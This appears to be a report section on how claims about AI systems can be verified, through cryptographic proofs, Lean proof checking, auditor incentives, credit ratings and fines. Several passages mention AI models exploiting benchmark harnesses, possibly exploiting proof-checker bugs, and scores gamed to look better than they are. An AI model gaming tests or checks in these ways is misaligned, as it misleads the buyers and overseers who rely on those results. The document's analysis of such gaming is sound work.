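A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. To prove a benchmark score, the seller first publishes a commitment to the model, which identifies it like a fingerprint. The seller then runs the model on the questions, records every intermediate number and writes the calculation as equations that these numbers must satisfy. Finally, the seller answers random challenges about the equations. A seller who used another model or changed an answer would almost certainly fail.

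The challenges are cheap to check because they test many steps at once. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If a seller claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the multiplication takes a billion small ones. A reader can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and check that

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

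which takes three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Real systems use a related method called sumcheck, which can reduce a claim about a sum of a billion terms to about 30 short rounds of questions.

Producing the proof is much harder than checking it, because the seller has to account for every intermediate number in exact arithmetic, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the available systems. Methods that need less computation prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a model's performance only on questions that an auditor picks after the seller has committed to the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only part of the calculation, so one check could miss a small deviation.

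| Method | Model size (parameters) | Seller's time to produce a proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 13 billion | About 13 minutes per 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| Proof on an auditor's questions | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Partial check | 7 billion | Milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

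At the full-proof rate, 500 questions of 2,048 tokens each would take one GPU four and a half days. The 3.7 million tokens that an average attempt used in the Dreadnode study would take nearly 17 days, while an auditor's 100 questions of 512 tokens each would take less than four hours. These times may soon fall. Xia and colleagues' review also lists a figure from the company Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would cut the 17 days to about 19 hours.

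Neither an enclave nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that a test measures anything useful. If a model has memorised the questions, or a flaw in the harness marks every answer correct, the proof of its perfect score is still valid. A seller could also run the test 50 times and prove only the best result. Designers therefore have to repair the harness first, as Wang and colleagues did with BenchJack, and sellers have to commit to a single run before it starts.

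### Letting a computer check the argument

In mathematics, a reader can accept a result without trusting its author. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, so nobody needs to trust the proof's source (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes). The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a few basic assumptions.

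On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

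Writing such proofs used to be the slow part. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a page of a textbook, but without that factor it would still be 6,640 hours.

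Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn about a Lean certificate: "It does not say that the statement means what you think it means." Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so.

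This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the statement. Other theorems rest on definitions that Mathlib lacks. To be sure that a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups proves the right thing, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions.

The checker can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in bugs found with AI help in Lean's kernel and other checkers. An AI system asked for a proof could in principle exploit such a bug, as models have exploited benchmark harnesses, although Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. There are now 36 checkers, so a false proof would have to get past several at once. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof of its own correctness, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

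Another objection, from *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), is that when AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may produce a valid proof that follows a different argument. The paper shows that this happened with OpenAI's fluid-flow proof. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, as long as the formal statement is right. But it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on one of its steps.

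Some claims about software can be checked in the same way, if they specify exactly what a program must do for every possible input. Examples are that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, that an encryption routine computes the right function, or that a compiler preserves the meaning of the code it translates. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that it preserves meaning. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers with millions of random programs and found bugs in every one. The bugs in CompCert were all outside the part that the proof covered, even though the researchers used about six years of processor time searching for bugs in it.

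A proof of this kind used to be practical only for small, critical programs. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If AI reduces that work as much as it has in mathematics, a coding agent could deliver a proof with each program, and the buyer wouldn't need to know the agent's benchmark score. The buyer would still have to read the specification, and the proof would rule out only the failures the specification describes. For example, a program proven never to misuse memory could still reveal a password through the time it takes to respond.

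Most claims AI companies advertise are not of this kind. Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a chatbot's advice good, and a claim that an assistant will fix 80% of a customer's bugs depends on bugs the customer hasn't found yet.

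## Who keeps the verifiers honest?

Verifiers are most reliable when the companies they check can't choose, pay or dismiss them, and when someone else rechecks a sample of their work. In software and AI, however, sellers usually hire their own auditors. A buyer who can't judge a coding assistant is often no better at judging the auditor who approved it, so the lemons problem can reappear among auditors. Lax auditors charge less and pass more clients, so careful ones struggle to find work. Legal penalties for false claims can also help, but most penalties in AI cases have been too small to worry a profitable seller.

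### Why a certifier might tell buyers very little

A certifier with no competitors can make a lot of money while telling buyers almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, under some conditions, such a certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

Suppose half the tools on sale are worth $100 to buyers and half are worth $20, and the sellers have already built them. A certifier charges $39 and approves any tool worth at least $20, which means all of them. Certified tools sell for their average value of $60. Buyers assume an uncertified tool is bad and offer $20 for it. Paying for the certificate leaves a seller with $21, so every seller pays. The certifier collects almost two-thirds of what buyers spend, even though its certificate doesn't help them tell good tools from bad ones.

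The result changes if good sellers can leave. In the earlier dollar example, a good tool costs $70 to supply, so its seller won't accept $60. The certifier earns the most by approving only good tools, which sell for $100, and charging their sellers the whole $30 margin. If it also approved a share *b* of the bad tools and charged all sellers the same fee, its income per good tool would fall to 30 − 50*b* dollars.

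Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In the first example, a rival could approve only the $100 tools, charge $50 and leave their sellers with $50 instead of $21. But this works only if buyers know which certifier is stricter. If buyers can't tell the certificates apart, sellers will choose the cheapest and most lenient certifier.

*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier gives sellers a reason to improve their products, though they improve them less than they would if buyers could see quality directly. But sellers may also try to bribe the certifier. A certificate that reveals nothing isn't worth a bribe, but it also gives sellers no reason to improve. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) shows that a certifier can sometimes resist bribes by making its results slightly noisy,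 in a way that makes honest certification more attractive to the best producers.

Certifiers may have good reasons to withhold detail. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, issues a pass or fail and typically keeps the exact results confidential. *Coarse Grades* argues that when certification is voluntary, simple labels can inform the public better than detailed scores because more companies take part. The maker of an adequate refrigerator might apply for a pass but not for a published score of 61 out of 100.

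Even honest certification can hurt good sellers who can't afford it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that it can make the uncertified part of a market collapse. In the dollar example, with 80 good tools and 20 bad ones, uncertified tools sell for $84. If 60 of the good sellers buy certificates, only 20 of the 40 remaining uncertified tools are good. The uncertified price falls to $60, and the last 20 good sellers leave. These sellers are likely to be small developers, who have few sales over which to spread the cost of an audit.

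### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor the plant hires and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

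The old system had strict rules on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

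Independent engineers checked the auditors' reports by measuring pollution at the same places. The auditors reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit (75–100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

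1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all pollution readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. These figures imply that the false-pass rate, here the share of readings over the limit that were reported as within it, fell from about 65% to 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly only at plants with the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

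Average pollution at the plants with the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings.

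The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when auditors started earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Together, the changes nearly doubled the cost of an audit.

AI developers could similarly pay into a fund that assigns each new model to a tester and pays a second tester to repeat a fifth of the runs. But plants in Gujarat had a strong reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and about a tenth of them had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the experiment. A tester who exposes a gamed benchmark score has to rely on buyers to act on the finding.

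### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had much the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors, with far more money involved. A bank that turned mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agency that rated them. If one agency seemed likely to give a low rating, the bank could go to another. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It eventually downgraded 83% of those it rated that highly in 2006.

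The agencies also made the honest mistake of underestimating how far house prices could fall nationwide, as did many people with nothing to sell. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite also point to bias. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients.

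Moody's and Standard & Poor's had built their reputations over most of a century, but that didn't keep their ratings of mortgage bonds reliable. When buyers lost faith in the ratings, new issues of US mortgage bonds without government backing fell from over $1 trillion in 2006 to almost nothing by 2009. This looks a lot like a lemons market, though falling house prices would have done great damage anyway.

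In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks up front for reviewing bonds, so that the agencies' pay would depend less on a favourable rating. Issuers still choose and pay the main agencies.

### Who pays for AI tests?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them said they hadn't known.

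Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back as an independent check.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used more computing power and had tested a different set of problems, and OpenAI said it had tuned the public version for everyday use. But nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce its 25%, and readers who knew that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark found it hard to dismiss the possibility that it had trained on the problems.

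Leaderboard operators have a similar conflict of interest when they sell services to the companies they rank. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. By December those sales were running at about $30 million a year. The company says nobody can pay for a place on its public leaderboard, and there is no evidence that anyone has bought a better rank. The subtler risk is that an operator sets rules, such as how many private versions a developer can test, to suit its largest customers.

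### The allegations against Delve

Many business customers won't buy software until the seller shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant describes how well the seller protects customer data. The seller chooses and pays the accountant, as in Gujarat. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that collects evidence for these audits and helps customers prepare for them.

In March 2026 an anonymous former client of Delve alleged that the company produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for "certification mills that rubber stamp reports" (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that independent, licensed auditors test each customer's controls and issue the final reports, that the reports look alike because of shared standards, and that its pre-written documents are only templates for customers to edit.

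Delve later conceded some failings, though not fraud. Its chief executive, Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting automation that interacted with auditors' work. He also said the accuser had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen company data and taken it out of context.

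Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the start-up from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). None of these accounts comes from a court or a regulator, so the central allegations remain unproven.

Whether or not the allegations were true, Delve's honest customers could no longer rely on their reports to reassure buyers. The author of a good paper in a Hindawi journal had a similar problem. Delve said it had more than 1,700 customers, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms, so they evidently still expected a SOC 2 report to be worth having.

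Buyers could also read the reports more carefully. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says such cases are probably unusual but warns that companies may accept a report without looking at what the auditor examined or how.

### Checking the auditors

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, runs a system in which other accountants review the work of firms that issue SOC 2 reports. In May 2026 it told reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough, and that they may need to compare about five from the same firm if they see warning signs such as implausibly quick audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across audits can show that a firm isn't meeting professional standards.

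Peer review resembles the rechecks in Gujarat but is weaker. Reviewers mainly read the auditor's files, while the engineers there measured the pollution again. Audit firms also generally choose and pay their reviewers, which repeats the original conflict of interest. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a security vendor's blog post, points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review.

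The United States supervises audits of publicly traded companies more strictly. After accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, Congress created a board in 2002 that inspects auditors and can fine them. In its 2025 inspections, the board found significantly fewer audits with too little evidence than a year earlier, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

A verifier could also share the cost of its mistakes. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a certification for AI systems and agents that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in October 2026. If an insurer had to pay when a product it had certified failed, it would lose money by approving bad products, even if their developers had paid for the certificates.

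### How much do fines add?

A legal penalty raises the expected cost of gaming by the size of the fine times the chance of paying it. In the dollar example, gaming has to cost $50 a sale to keep good sellers in the market. If the exploit is almost free, the expected fine has to make up nearly all of that. For a seller with 10,000 sales and a one-in-twenty chance of paying, the fine would have to be about $10 million.

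US penalties for false AI claims have been much smaller. The cases in the table come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. All seven companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

| Company | Agency | Disputed claim | Payment and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | FTC | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | None; final order August 2025 |
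| IntelliVision | FTC | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | None; final order January 2025 |
| DoNotPay | FTC | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | $193,000; final order February 2025 |
| accessiBe | FTC | Its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people | $1 million; final order April 2025 |
| Delphia | SEC | It used clients' data in AI that guided investments | $225,000; settled March 2024 |
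| Global Predictions | SEC | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000; settled March 2024 |
| Presto Automation | SEC | Its AI took restaurant orders without human help | None; settled January 2025 |

If a company makes 10,000 sales and has a one-in-twenty chance of having to pay, a payment like accessiBe's $1 million would add $5 per sale to the cost of gaming, and one like DoNotPay's $193,000 would add about $1. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek up to about $53,000 per violation if the company breaks the resulting order. Small companies may also be unable to pay, and the SEC considered Presto's poor finances when it imposed no penalty.

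The FTC can also reverse its own orders. In 2024 it banned the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that could write detailed fake reviews, but it withdrew the order in December 2025 because it considered the order an unjustified burden on AI.

Much larger penalties are possible. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 for each of roughly 590,000 cars. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its mortgage ratings. The Justice Department said this was more than the company had earned from those ratings between 2002 and 2007. But a fine equal to the profit deters only a company that is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the fine would have to be five times the profit.

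Prison may worry executives more than fines do. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against a former manager at a government contractor for allegedly making false claims about meeting federal security standards, according to WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026). In April 2026 they charged two former executives of the AI education company iLearningEngines. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) explains that this indictment concerns the company's finances, not how well its AI worked. Shareholders can also sue. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* cites a class action against the lending company Upstart as a sign that shareholders are paying closer attention to what companies say about AI.

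Some countries make it easier to punish an unsupported claim. In Canada, a seller that advertises a product's performance must prove it tested the product properly. The maximum penalty for a company's first violation is C$10 million or three times what it gained, whichever is greater. If the gain can't be calculated, the limit can be 3% of the company's worldwide revenue. A penalty of three times the gain would deter sellers with more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. British advertisers must hold evidence for factual claims before they publish them. Since April 2025, the UK competition regulator has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, but its fines for a first offence are much weaker.

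### Can a benchmark score be false?

An exact score is much easier to challenge than a slogan. Courts generally treat claims like "the smartest model yet" as harmless boasting, but anyone can test a claim of 98% accuracy. Workado made that claim about its detector, and the FTC said independent testing had found the detector to be only 53% accurate on general text.

Gamed scores are harder to challenge because they can be literally true. If an exploit makes a harness report that a model passed 95% of its tasks, the model did score 95%. But US law also covers true statements that mislead, so a regulator could argue that customers took the score as evidence of coding ability. The developer might reply that it had disclosed an unusual setup, as Meta partly did with Llama 4 Maverick, or that it didn't know the model had cheated. The second defence is weaker against the FTC, which doesn't have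 to prove intent to deceive.

Buyers have sued over gamed benchmarks. Some accused Intel of manipulating scores to make its Pentium 4 processor look faster. Intel denied it but agreed in 2014 to pay $15 to each eligible buyer and $4 million to charity. Others accused Samsung of programming its Galaxy S4 phone to run faster when it detected a benchmark app, and Samsung agreed in 2019 to pay owners up to $10 each. Both companies settled, so neither case established when a gamed score counts as a false claim.

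Stricter enforcement could lead cautious companies to publish fewer scores, including honest ones, if companies were sued over exact scores but not over slogans.
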